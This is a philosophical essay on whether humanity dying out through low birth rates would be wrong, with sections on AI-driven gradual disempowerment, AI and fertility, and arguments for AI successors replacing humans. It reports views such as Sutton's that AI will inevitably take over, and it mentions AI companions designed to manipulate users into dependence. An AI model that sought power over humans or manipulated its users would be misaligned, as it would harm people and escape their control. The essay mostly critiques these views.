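This kind of pressure has been a failure of particular governments, but AI could make it widespread. AI researchers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a loss of human influence that can happen without a sudden rebellion by machines. Governments, companies and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to keep them going. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to them. That reason becomes much weaker if the government can get most of its revenue by taxing AI profits.

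The process could reinforce itself. Companies that replace their staff with machines become richer and gain more influence over laws, which they can use to make replacement easier. AI systems may also produce much of the news, art and companionship that shape what people want, making it harder for people to organise against the change. The researchers who developed this argument think people could eventually lose the resources they need to live. They also think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it.

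If machines did people's work better, would-be parents might notice the effects early, because raising a child is a twenty-year investment in a person. Officials who once valued each baby as a future nurse or taxpayer might now consider only the cost of schooling, and investors would have little reason to fund universities. Nobody would forbid a couple who wanted two children from having them, but the couple might find that the nearest maternity ward had closed, that a good school cost more than they received in benefits and that a data centre company had outbid them for a house.

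Such a couple choose to be childless, perhaps wisely given their circumstances, but a voluntary choice can still result from a wrong. If a mining company illegally closes its safer pits, a miner who takes a job in the dangerous one does so voluntarily, but he has a complaint against the company. The couple likewise have a complaint against whoever failed to provide the medical care, schooling or fair share of the wealth produced by machines that they were owed.

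So all the conditions of the standard case could hold, and people could still die out because institutions had abandoned them. To conclude that nobody is wronged, we have to add that people had the resources and services they were entitled to, and that these would have enabled them to raise children.

This condition might hold easily, as some people expect. Pensioners live comfortably on savings and public payments although nobody needs their labour, and all of humanity might live the same way on its property and a share of AI profits. But today's pensioners have votes and working relatives, and the governments that pay them still depend on a human workforce. It would be reckless to assume that payments would continue for centuries once governments no longer depended on human workers.

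If people shared generously in the wealth from AI, it would be much easier to tell whether childlessness was chosen, because everyone could afford a home and time off work. If births then rose, UNFPA's account of the obstacles would look correct. If births stayed low, people would have preferred other things, as Kearney and Levine's account suggests, and would have little to complain about.

### What demographers know about AI and births

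Researchers have barely begun to measure whether AI raises or lowers the number of births. Adserà's essay describes several ways it could do either. AI might put some people out of work and make others more productive. It might improve fertility treatment, mainly for those who can pay. Monitoring software could lengthen the working day, while household robots could reduce the time people spend on housework and care afterwards. She cites a survey in which 65 AI researchers in Japan and the UK estimated that, within a decade, machines could take over 39 per cent of the time people spend on domestic tasks. Their estimate was 44 per cent for housework but only 28 per cent for caring, which parents of young children most need help with. Adserà doesn't estimate the overall effect on births.

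In the mathematical model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises incomes and people respond by having slightly more children, while longer lives push fertility down. If the model is right, governments would raise birth rates more by reducing the time that raising children takes than by slowing automation. But wages rise with AI in this simplified economy, so the result is little guide to a world in which most people have no wages.

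The best evidence on actual families concerns industrial robots, an older technology than generative AI. For *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden*, Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy (2026) linked Swedish population registers from 1994 to 2017 with data on robots. On average, robots made little difference to births. Workers with less education became less likely to have children when robots spread through their industry, while the effect on highly educated workers was neutral or positive. Matysiak and colleagues conclude that robots are unlikely to explain why Swedish fertility fell from 1.98 in 2010 to 1.43 in 2024. *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing* likewise finds no overall effect of robots on the average age at which Europeans have their first child, although births came earlier in some regions and later in others. Generative AI may affect different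 workers, since it can do office work that industrial robots can't. Young people in the occupations most exposed to it are already finding fewer jobs, and unstable work tends to delay parenthood.

AI might also reduce births by changing how people spend their evenings. Smartphones are a worrying precedent. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* uses the fact that only AT&T carried the iPhone in America from 2007 to 2011, so access depended on AT&T's coverage. It finds that access reduced births by 4.5 to 8 per cent among women aged 15 to 19, and that the phone's spread explains between a third and a half of the fall in American fertility, apparently in part because people spent less time together in person. Some of the missing births would probably have come from unplanned teenage pregnancies.

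AI companions might have a stronger effect, because they can replace a partner as well as distract people from finding one. In *Digital Desire*, Grace, Li and Ajao-Rotimi reviewed 32 studies of relationships with AI, some of which reported that users had become less interested in human romance. Grace and colleagues consider an effect on births plausible, but nobody has yet demonstrated one in a whole population. The studies mostly sampled people who already used these apps, many of whom may have been lonely to begin with.

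If AI companions reduce births, whether their users have freely chosen childlessness will depend on how the companions work. A man who knows what he is doing and prefers a machine to a wife is exercising his freedom. But if the company has trained its product to make him anxious about meeting real people so that he keeps paying, it has manipulated and wronged him, even if it doesn't care whether he has children.

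### The minority that carries on

Even if nearly everyone freely chose to have few children, some people would probably want large families. The right to found a family protects them, so a majority that accepted extinction could only try to persuade them. Extinction without rights violations therefore requires nearly everyone to keep choosing small families for centuries.

Suppose that 1 per cent of 8 billion people, or 80 million, have 2.5 children per woman and that their descendants do the same. Replacement is 2.1, so each generation is 2.5 ÷ 2.1 = 1.19 times the size of the one before. At that rate, the group grows a hundredfold, to 8 billion, in about 26 generations, or nearly 800 years.

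Humanity would not come close to extinction in the meantime. If the other 99 per cent had 1.4 children per woman, the minority would outnumber them after eight generations. The total population would fall to a low of about 600 million, roughly its size in the seventeenth century, and then grow again. By the time the minority reached 8 billion, only about 200,000 descendants of the majority would be left.

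Even 1 per cent is far more than survival requires. By the highest estimate of the minimum viable population, 40,000 people living near one another would be enough, or one in 200,000 people alive today.

The calculation assumes that children copy their parents. In *After the Spike* (2025), a book about the coming decline in population, the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso reply that birth rates in high-fertility groups are falling too, and that some of their children leave and have small families like everybody else. The table shows how much this matters for a group that starts with 80 million people. It assumes that those who leave never return and that nobody joins.

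| Children per woman | Share of children who stay | Change per generation | Time to reach 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 100% | +19% | 26 generations (800 years) |
| 2.5 | 90% | +7% | 67 generations (2,000 years) |
| 2.5 | 80% | −5% | never |
| 4 | 80% | +52% | 11 generations (330 years) |
| 4 | 50% | −5% | never |

A group with 2.5 children per woman starts to shrink if more than 16 per cent of its children leave, while a group with four children per woman can lose almost half and still grow. Dissenters who are only slightly keener on children than their neighbours are therefore unlikely to prevent human extinction.

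Spears and Geruso, quoted by Chappell in *Debate*, also report that none of the 26 countries where lifetime births fell below 1.9 per woman has ever returned above replacement. They calculate that if humanity stays on its present course, fewer than 150 billion people will ever be born, including the 120 billion born already. The 26 countries' record makes a quick recovery unlikely, but it covers only a few generations, and a national average can go on falling while a small group within the country grows. Humanity would die out this way only if every group fell below replacement and stayed there.

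Spears and Geruso's reply is more convincing if the same influence reaches every group at once. The Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates* says that the Amish, a Christian community that avoids much modern technology, have the highest fertility in the United States, and that the Amish groups with the most children avoid phones completely. Phones may not be the reason, since groups that reject them are also strict about many other things. But if AI does reduce births, people who refuse to use it are the most likely to keep having children, and they would have to go on refusing while machines ran everything around them. They would also depend on institutions that might not need them to provide land, water and legal protection.

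The children of dissenters who keep having large families have rights as well. A community that kept 95 per cent of its young people by denying them an education, or by cutting off anyone who left, would have a good chance of outlasting everyone else, but only by restricting its members' freedom. Children who know about other ways of life and can afford to leave may well choose smaller families. The rights that protect dissenters from interference by the majority also protect their children from being kept in the community by such methods. Nobody would be wronged if the last large families disappeared because their sons and daughters preferred to live differently.

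## Does the loss of future lives make it wrong, and would AI lives make up for it?

Even if extinction by non-replacement wrongs nobody, it could still be wrong because it would prevent an enormous amount of happiness. For this reason, Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes" in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. As a utilitarian, he held that the right act is whatever produces the most happiness. He observed that common sense lets people stay single because there is no danger that the population will run short. In the standard case it does run short, so people cannot use that excuse.

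Sidgwick held that the refusal would be so great a crime only if human happiness is superior to that of other animals, as most people believe. This condition also matters for machines, though he was not thinking of them. A utilitarian might not object to human extinction if happier beings replaced humanity.

### The argument from additional lives

Sidgwick held the total view, on which an outcome is better if the total welfare of everyone who ever lives is higher. Ten billion people at a welfare level of 5 have a total welfare of 50 billion, while twelve billion at level 4.5 have 54 billion. The larger population is therefore better on this view, even though its members are worse off on average.

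Frick, who defends the procreation asymmetry, reconstructs and then rejects the argument from additional lives for human survival.

1. If humanity survives, many more people will live than if it dies out soon.
2. Their lives will, on the whole, be worth living.
3. Other things being equal, an outcome is better if it contains additional lives worth living.
4. It would therefore be better if humanity survived.
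5. We have a moral reason to bring about better outcomes, and it is stronger the greater the improvement.
6. We therefore have a strong moral reason to make sure that humanity survives.

Bostrom conservatively estimates that the future could contain at least 10^16 lives, or more than 80,000 for every person born so far. With that many lives at stake, even a small chance of preserving the future could outweigh almost anything else.

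It is less certain that those lives would be good on the whole. Mogensen recounts that Parfit asked late in life whether the good in humanity's future would outweigh the suffering, and leaned towards yes. But Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. The effect on animals also matters, since a utilitarian counts their suffering. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has to forecast whether the future would be good overall, and a pessimist could use the same reasoning to support extinction.

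The total view also implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. However happy a population is, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. For example, 600 billion people at level 0.1 have more total welfare than 10 billion at level 5. Many philosophers reject the total view for this reason, but the argument from additional lives doesn't require it. Someone could think that a billion more lives at level 5 would improve the world while denying that any number of lives at level 0.1 could make up for losing them.

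Even if extinction would be a worse outcome, choosing not to have children may not be wrong. Sidgwick could call that choice a crime because utilitarians make no exception for people's own plans. Most others who accept that the loss of future lives makes extinction worse will say that the last generations have a reason to have children, but that other reasons may outweigh it.

### Is adding a happy person neutral?

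Frick rejects the claim that additional happy lives make an outcome better. According to what the philosopher and economist John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. If that is right, the 10^16 missing lives give us no reason to object to the standard case. Broome finds the intuition attractive but argues that it leads to contradictions.

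Consider three outcomes. Each number is one person's welfare, and the fourth person, Dee, may never exist.

- R = (5, 5, 5, no one)
- S = (5, 5, 5, 1)
- T = (5, 5, 5, 4)

Suppose adding Dee is neutral, meaning it leaves the world exactly as good as before. Then S and T are both as good as R, so they must be equally good. But T is plainly better than S, because Dee is better off and nobody is worse off.

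A defender can reply that "neutral" does not mean "equally good". Some things are hard to rank, such as a career in law and a career in music, and a slightly higher salary in law does not settle which is better. Perhaps R is neither better nor worse than S, nor exactly as good.

Broome's reply is known as the greediness objection. It adds an outcome, U = (4, 5, 5, 4), in which Dee exists and the first person, Ann, has 1 less than in R. If Dee's existence is neutral and Ann's loss is bad, U ought to be worse than R. But U is better than S, since Dee gains 3 and Ann loses only 1. If R were better than U, it would therefore also be better than S, which contradicts the neutrality of adding Dee. So the defender has to admit that U is not worse than R, which means that Dee's supposedly neutral existence has cancelled out Ann's loss.

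The same reasoning applies when some people never exist. It implies that (4, 5, 5, no one) is not worse than S, even though Ann is worse off and Dee never lives. An extinction that harmed living people might then be no worse than survival, which hardly anyone who finds neutrality attractive wants to accept.

Frick answers that our reasons to promote people's welfare depend on their existing. He compares them with our reasons to keep promises. If you promise to meet a friend at noon, you have a reason to be there, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Similarly, if Dee will exist, we have a reason to make her life go well, but that gives us no reason to create her.

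This explains each comparison separately. Dee's welfare gives us no reason to choose S or T over R. If she will exist anyway, we should choose T over S. We should choose R over U, because Ann's loss counts against U and nothing counts in its favour. If R, S and T are all available, we may choose R or T but not S, because anyone who creates Dee should give her the better life. Broome gets his contradictions by combining the pairs into a single ranking, and Frick denies that reasons have to combine that way.

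A drawback of this view is that whether a choice is acceptable depends on what else is available, which may seem odd. Creating Dee at level 1 is fine if the only alternative is not creating her, but wrong if she could have been created at level 4. Other parts of morality work similarly. The philosopher Joe Horton imagines two children in a collapsing building. You may refuse to save either if doing so would mean losing your arms. But if you accept that sacrifice and could save both children without losing anything more, you may not save only one.

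Frick's answer therefore makes neutrality consistent, at least as a view about our reasons, but it doesn't show that neutrality is true. Someone who shares Parfit's judgement that the thousand-year life would be a terrible bargain for humanity will still think that good lives are a reason to continue. The argument from additional lives depends on which judgement is more convincing, and philosophers have not settled that.

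### How bad other people think it would be

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), close to the midpoint. This fits the neutrality intuition, though an average near the middle could also result from strong disagreement. In the same study, 78 per cent said human extinction would be bad. People who thought an extra happy person improves the world were somewhat more likely to call extinction bad.

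The main experiments adapted Parfit's comparison of peace with two nuclear wars. Participants considered no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Schubert and colleagues used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes from best to worst in that order then said which difference was greater. Anyone who thought the step from 80 to 100 per cent was worse than the step from nothing to 80 counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

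Other participants received different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilised 80 or 100 per cent of people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to think about the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression if it survived. The samples were 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States.

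| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | Found extinction uniquely bad, US |
|---|---|---|
| People are killed | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras are killed | 44% | 35% |
| People are sterilised | 47% | 29% |
| People are killed, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People are killed, and survival would lead to a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Most people focused on the dead when they imagined billions of deaths. The loss of the future mattered more when people were sterilised and nobody died, at least in Britain. In the American sample, the difference between the sterilisation and killing versions fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). In the combined samples, 39 per cent found extinction uniquely bad in the sterilisation version and 22 per cent in the killing version. This suggests that the effect is real but probably smaller in the United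 States.

The sterilisation version is the closest to the standard case, but it still has victims. Someone who thinks it is terrible to sterilise billions of people against their will has a reason to think the first step is larger. The experiment doesn't show what people would say if everyone had chosen to be childless. They might care even more about the lost future, since it would be the only loss, or they might think a free choice makes the loss acceptable.

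The answers also changed greatly with small changes in wording. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people neglect the long term until something reminds them of it, and that careful reflection might lead more of them to Parfit's view. In support, they found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Among 28 people who already considered reducing extinction risks the most important cause, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder. But telling people that the future will be wonderful can also steer their answers, because it gives them something much better than the real future to regret losing. The bottom row of the table therefore cannot show what they think about losing an ordinary future.

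*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five later studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but people thought it would have to be around 30 per cent before prevention became the highest priority. Someone who accepted the argument from additional lives and Bostrom's numbers would set that threshold far lower. Giving participants reasons did little to change their priorities, which makes it less likely that reflection would lead most people to accept Parfit's view.

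A further experiment separates the length of humanity's future from the amount of happiness in it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, asked people to compare a million people at a time for 300,000 years with a billion people at a time for 300 years. Both futures contain the same number of people and the same total happiness, so the total view counts them as equally good. Participants preferred the longer one, so they seem to care about something the total view leaves out.

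### When AI minds would count for more

The argument from additional lives is that a life worth living makes the world better, whoever lives it. It therefore applies equally to AI successors that are conscious and happy.

Suppose that either 10 billion people could continue at welfare level 5, for a total of 50 billion, or 100 billion AI minds could replace them using the same land and energy. The AI minds' total welfare would be 800 billion if they are conscious with a welfare of 8 each, and zero if they are not conscious. If the probability that they are conscious is *p*, their expected total is *p* × 800 billion, which exceeds 50 billion when *p* is greater than 6.25 per cent. Anyone who wants to maximise expected welfare would then have to favour replacement, even if they think the AI minds are very likely not conscious.

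The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption changed | Chance of consciousness above which replacement is better |
|---|---|
| None | 6.25% |
| AI minds are only as happy as people | 10% |
| Human welfare counts double | 12.5% |
| A quarter of conscious AI minds suffer, at −8 | 12.5% |
| There are only 10 billion AI minds | 62.5% |
| Half of conscious AI minds suffer, at −8 | never |

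Many philosophers believe that some beings have a higher moral status than others, so that the same benefit counts for more when it goes to a being of higher status. But if the AI minds were certain to be conscious, human welfare would have to count sixteen times as much as theirs for the two futures to be equally good. Moral status might not favour humans anyway, because if people rank above mice for their intelligence, a more intelligent machine might rank above people.

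The risk of suffering is a better reason for caution. Mogensen notes that digital minds could make the future extremely good or extremely bad, because they would be easy to copy and could have experiences no animal has. The way people treat animals suggests they might also mistreat minds they regard as tools. In the standard case, the machines run the world themselves, so people would no longer be mistreating them, but the machines still might not enjoy their existence.

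Consciousness may also be the wrong test for moral status. Some philosophers think a being with preferences could matter morally even if it felt nothing. If they are right, unconscious AI successors might have interests, but it would be hard to compare a frustrated preference that nobody feels with a human life at level 5.

Even a strict believer in the total view need not rush into replacement. If there is a 7 per cent chance that the machines feel anything, replacing people has a higher expected total welfare than keeping them (56 billion against 50 billion), but also a 93 per cent chance of leaving a world with no welfare at all. Nobody could undo that once the last people had died. If another century of research might show whether the machines feel anything, waiting would usually be better.

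People and AI minds also need not compete. If there is room for both, the total is 850 billion, which is better than either population alone. Replacement improves on that only if the resources that support one person could support several happy AI minds instead.

### Shiller's case for replacement

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that people should eventually bring about humanity's extinction so that artificial beings with better lives can use the Earth's resources. Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally. They could be conscious, fall in love and appreciate a mathematical theorem. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, with little regard for their well-being, so they age, hurt each other and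 want things they can't have, but a designer could leave out most of these problems.

He adds a moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, which is that we should make future people's lives much better whenever we would have to give up little by comparison, even if doing so changes who will exist. He supports it by comparing it with a principle that most people accept, that we should not gain a little for ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations. Most people think this kind of harm is wrong even when, as with Parfit's cheap energy policy, its victims would not otherwise have existed.

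Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this ban on harm should also accept the duty to benefit. A choice that determines who exists doesn't raise or lower any particular person's well-being, so we can't appeal here to the idea that lowering people's well-being is worse than failing to raise it. A ban on lowering future well-being therefore forbids choosing a worse-off population when a better-off one is possible, which amounts to requiring the better-off one. He also points out that almost every major policy has some bad effects in the far future, so if we counted only those, we could hardly do anything.

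Given these premises, Shiller concludes that once artificial lives can be significantly better than human ones and use resources more efficiently, we should stop creating humans and create artificial beings instead. He compares this with the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the child likely to have the best life out of those they could have. Shiller thinks it makes no moral difference that the child would be made of silicon.

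He does not want anyone to be killed or forced to be childless. Humanity could have one final generation, or smaller and smaller generations until nobody was left, and the last people would live in relative comfort with their artificial progeny for company. He says that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to have natural children, and he doesn't insist that refusing to be replaced would be wrong, but he calls replacement "the good and decent thing" for us to do as a species. His proposal is the standard case with happy successors, except that people would choose extinction as a goal.

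Shiller answers three objections.

One objection is that imperfection makes lives better, because a life without obstacles might be happy but shallow. Shiller agrees that overcoming difficulties can be valuable, but thinks it very unlikely that evolution has given us exactly the right amount of misery. We don't, for example, teach children to manage money badly so that they will appreciate solvency later. If some limits are good for a person, designers could give them to artificial beings too, including whatever lifespan is best.

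**We could improve humans instead.** Medicine might cure ageing, and genetic changes might make people kinder. Shiller replies that it is probably easier to build a good mind from scratch than to repair a body not designed for repair. Even a perfected human would need food, space and possessions, while artificial beings might need far less.

**Humans add to the world's diversity.** That could be a reason to preserve our species, just as we preserve pandas without asking whether their lives are as good as ours. Shiller suggests that artificial beings could be far more varied than people, who share one basic body and psychology. Artificial beings might also leave more of the Earth to wild species. He adds that a token number of humans could live on in small communities, if the human species itself is worth keeping.

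### Where the case is weakest

Shiller accepts that sceptics may take his argument to show that one of its premises must be false. He thinks they could deny that artificial minds can be conscious, or that we could ever know whether they are. They could also insist that human beings have some value that successors cannot replace, although he thinks it would be arbitrary to say that our value lies in being natural. Finally, they could deny that we owe much to future generations, which he considers an extreme view.

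He says it is very reasonable to doubt that we could know whether machines are conscious, but warns that this doubt does not settle the moral question. Someone who opposes replacement only because of this doubt would have to support it if a reliable test showed that machines were conscious. Until then, the doubt is a good reason not to replace people, because the mistake would be permanent.

Sceptics have a further reply that Shiller underestimates, which is that his principle applies only if we would lose comparatively little by following it. Clare loses very little by waiting two months, because she still gets a child to raise. People who gave up having human descendants altogether might lose much more, particularly if Scheffler is right about how much their own activities depend on a human future. Artificial company would not comfort everyone, so the loss would be small only for those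 who did not much want humanity to continue. There may be many such people in the standard case, but Shiller's principle would give the others little reason to give up having descendants too.

The token community weakens the argument further. In the earlier example, each person uses resources that could support ten AI minds. A community of a million people, well above the highest estimate of the minimum viable population, would therefore displace 10 million AI minds out of 100 billion, reducing total AI welfare by 0.01 per cent. Shiller offers the community as a concession to people who value diversity, but with a loss that small, almost any reason to keep humanity would be enough. His argument supports a much smaller human population far better than it supports extinction.

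Rejecting the total view does not by itself defeat Shiller's argument. On Frick's account, we have no reason to create happy beings for their own sake, but if we are going to create someone, we should prefer the one whose life will go better. If we had to choose between a new generation of humans at welfare level 5 and one of conscious machines at level 8, this account would seem to favour the machines. Frick can resist that conclusion because he also thinks humanity is valuable in itself, but someone who cares only about the welfare of whoever comes next cannot give this reply.

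### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, regard extinction as a great loss but argue that we should prepare AI successors in case climate change or an incurable virus makes it unavoidable. The successors would be humanoid robots. Some would learn to imitate particular people, as a robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* learns to imitate a sick girl, and others could carry memories and traits typical of human beings.

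Such robots might not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça admit that much of what is valuable would then disappear, but they think some would remain. The robots could act in ways we would call moral, increase knowledge and perhaps restart life from chemicals, which could eventually lead to new conscious beings. They place the robots' value between that of a tool and that of a person.

Their plan needs a slow threat, because nobody could build a population of successors in the few minutes before a nuclear war. A decline caused by falling birth rates is slow enough, since it could take centuries. But it is harder to describe as an unavoidable disaster, because people in the standard case could still have more children. Humanity would need the insurance only because they kept choosing not to.

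Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, objects that the plan accepts extinction too quickly. The effort might do more good if we spent it on preventing disasters, including those caused by AI. If our successors could stop a hostile superintelligence from interfering with their creation, they could presumably also stop it from killing us. Erler concedes that having no plan for the worst case would be irresponsible.

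His stronger objection concerns consciousness. He thinks few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything, even if we became brilliant pianists or finished an ambitious novel. A world of unconscious machines making discoveries that nobody experiences seems no more valuable to him. He would find the proposal much more convincing if the successors were conscious. If they also continued the psychology of particular people, humanity might disappear as a species while those people survived, which Erler calls a "benign" extinction.

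In their reply, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça agree that preventing extinction comes first, but say that we can think about successors at the same time. They do not want successors as a way to hasten our end. They grant that an AI system that blindly followed orders would not preserve human value, but say that the successors they propose would protect human heritage and could create new forms of conscious life. They also suggest hybrid successors, built partly from lab-grown human brain tissue, which might have a better chance of being conscious.

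Erler is right about the central question. Unconscious robots that might one day recreate living creatures are valuable for what they might produce, as a seed bank is. If they never succeeded, it is hard to see what would be good about their thousands of years of attempts, which would add no value on the total view.

Lavazza and Vilaça also have to decide which traits and which people the robots should copy. They doubt that votes could settle this in time and propose a machine-learning system that would choose as neutrally as possible, perhaps after a democratic decision to use it. But developers would have to tell the system what counts as a good society before it could choose anyone. For instance, training it to avoid aggression would settle a question that Lavazza and Vilaça are unsure about, since they think a good society may sometimes need toughness.

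### Advocates of AI succession

Other writers welcome replacement even without a disaster. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defended the idea in the 1980s and 1990s. In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), Dietrich based his case on morality instead of happiness. He argued that evolution has built a tendency to rape, child abuse and discrimination into human nature, so education will not remove it. He added that humans are wiping out other species. He concluded that we should build machines with only our good qualities and then "exit, stage left".

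Dietrich considers the objection that such machines would lack wonder because they would be given a complete scientific outlook without the long history of myth and mystery behind ours, so they might see no reason to make art or do deep science. He replies that the old problems of philosophy, such as why anything is conscious, would puzzle them as much as they puzzle us.

The step from better machines to human extinction is weaker. Evolved tendencies don't fix how violent people are. People in medieval Europe killed each other many times more often than Europeans do now, though their genes were much the same. Even if people could not improve, kinder machines might restrain them and protect other species without replacing them.

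Today's best-known advocate is Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. In his 2023 talk "AI Succession", he argued that AI systems will inevitably take over from humans and that we should prepare for this instead of resisting it. He explained in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that no single authority controls humanity's decisions, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He thinks we can choose to regard AI systems as our offspring and be proud of them.

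Even if Sutton's prediction is right, the result may not be good. Old age is inevitable too, but people still try to delay it. And AI systems could gain most of the power while people kept having children. Sutton's comparison with offspring doesn't support extinction either, since parents can be proud of their children without wanting to die sooner.

Daniel Faggella, who writes and organises events about the future of AI, sets a higher standard. He wants people to create only a "worthy successor", a being so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future. He lists consciousness among its essential traits and opposes rushing to build powerful AI before anyone understands what would make a successor worthy. His position is close to Shiller's, and both leave unsolved the problem of how to recognise a conscious machine.

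These advocates probably speak for few people. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) reports a survey in which 71 per cent of Americans said sentient AIs should be treated with respect, but 85 per cent said AIs should remain subservient to humans. Neither question was about replacement, but people who want AI to stay subservient are unlikely to want it to take humanity's place. Their answers may partly reflect a fear of losing power while they are alive, which would not apply to machines that took over only after the last person had died.

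## Does humanity have a value of its own that should be preserved?

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, like a natural wonder, a great work of art or a culture. He rejects the argument that we should keep humanity going so that more happy people will exist. Someone who loves the Grand Canyon hopes it will last but does not wish for a second one, and Frick thinks we should care about humanity in a similar way.

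### Caring about humanity without counting people

Frick's argument has three steps.

1. Humanity has final value because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities.
2. The right response to something with final value includes caring whether it continues to exist.
3. We therefore have a reason to make sure that humanity survives.

On this view, humanity's survival doesn't depend on whether there are one billion people or ten billion, so a country that could feed another 50 million has no reason to produce them. As Mogensen notes, this fits what most people seem to want: for humanity to continue indefinitely, but not for the planet to hold as many people as it can. The view also lets Frick keep the procreation asymmetry, because the reason it gives for creating people is that humanity needs some new members in order to survive, just as an orchestra needs new players when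 the old ones retire.

In the standard case, Frick's argument gives a reason to prevent extinction even if the last people are content and nobody has wronged anyone. He adds that the reason is for humanity to survive "in a flourishing state". If our descendants' lives were not going to be worth living, he thinks the reason would presumably be outweighed or cancelled.

Frick's argument leaves open what has to survive. Its first step bases humanity's value on capacities that our species could lose and other beings could have. Genetically altered descendants might keep all these capacities but belong to a different species. It is also unclear how much flourishing Frick requires. If people lived long, healthy lives but left all research, art and government to machines, the species would survive but might lose what made it valuable.

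Mogensen doubts that final value fits well with the intuition of neutrality. In Broome's example, Dee's supposedly neutral existence cancelled out Ann's loss. The billions of people whom survival would add might likewise cancel out the final value it preserves, so we could not say that survival was better overall. Frick can answer as he answered Broome, by asking what reasons we have instead of ranking whole outcomes. Humanity's value gives us a reason to continue, and the happiness of possible people cannot cancel that reason because it gives us no reason either way. But he then has to give up the simpler claim that the world would be better with people in it.

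### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the left-wing political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) argues for a general bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu illustrate this in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013). Suppose Michelangelo had carved his David from a unique material and then realised he could make an even more beautiful Eve, but only by destroying David and reusing the material. If only the amount of beauty in the world mattered, he should do it. On Cohen's view he should not, because doing so would treat David as a mere container for beauty.

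Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the value it contains. The statue of David has particular value, so anyone has a reason to cherish it as the very thing it is. A wedding dress may have only personal value, which depends on its owner's relationship to it. Cohen thinks human beings have both kinds of value, because they are valuable creatures and because they are us. He would even keep some of our faults, and would hesitate to eliminate envy through a genetic change, because our bad traits are partly what make us the creatures we cherish.

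Cohen accepts that a large enough gain can outweigh the bias and justify replacing something, though we should still regret the loss. He also holds that justice always overrides the bias.

Pugh and colleagues raise a problem for applying this to humanity. Future people do not exist yet, so they have no existing value for anyone to conserve. Everyone alive in the standard case lives a full life, so it may seem that nobody destroys anything valuable. Cohen therefore has to assume that humanity itself is an existing thing, which is reasonable. One of his examples is All Souls College in Oxford, which has outlived many generations of fellows. If the present fellows never appointed anyone else, the college would end as surely as if they had demolished it.

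Cohen's bias applies even though nobody attacks humanity in the standard case. Handfield's *A good exit* explains that the bias forbids us to destroy valuable things ourselves and also gives us a reason to prevent their destruction. Scheffler similarly traces our concern for later generations to a conservative disposition to sustain the things we value, according to a summary of his lectures, the University of Oxford's *2015 Uehiro Lectures* (2015).

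Some of Cohen's examples may have a simpler explanation. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who want the best outcome can explain many of them by counting a thing's history as part of its value. David has five centuries of admiration that the new Eve lacks. If Michelangelo had finished Eve yesterday and wanted to break it up for something better, few people would object. This explanation still favours keeping humanity, which has a much longer history than any statue.

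### Is humanity worth keeping?

Mogensen points out that Cohen wants to conserve things that are valuable on the whole, not merely in some respect. Cohen would not conserve an unjust institution just because it has beautiful ceremonies. Humanity has produced great art and science, but also terrible cruelty. Nozick wrote in 1989 that, after the Holocaust, it "would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended", because the species had lost its worthy status.

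Crimes committed by some humans are a reason to worry about what humanity will do next, but they don't cancel the value of other people or of humanity's achievements. The claim that they do seems to treat humanity as a single wrongdoer. The victims of the Holocaust were human too, as were the people who hid them, and nobody born centuries later will share the guilt of those who carried it out.

The damage people do to other species is a harder objection to answer, because on Cohen's own view it counts against preserving humanity. Mogensen cites evidence that mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have been dying out over the past 500 years at least as fast as in the five great mass extinctions. At that rate, the losses could match those events within as little as 300 years. Someone who wants to preserve valuable things has a reason to preserve these species too. New species may eventually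 evolve to take their place, but for Cohen a replacement does not make up for what was lost.

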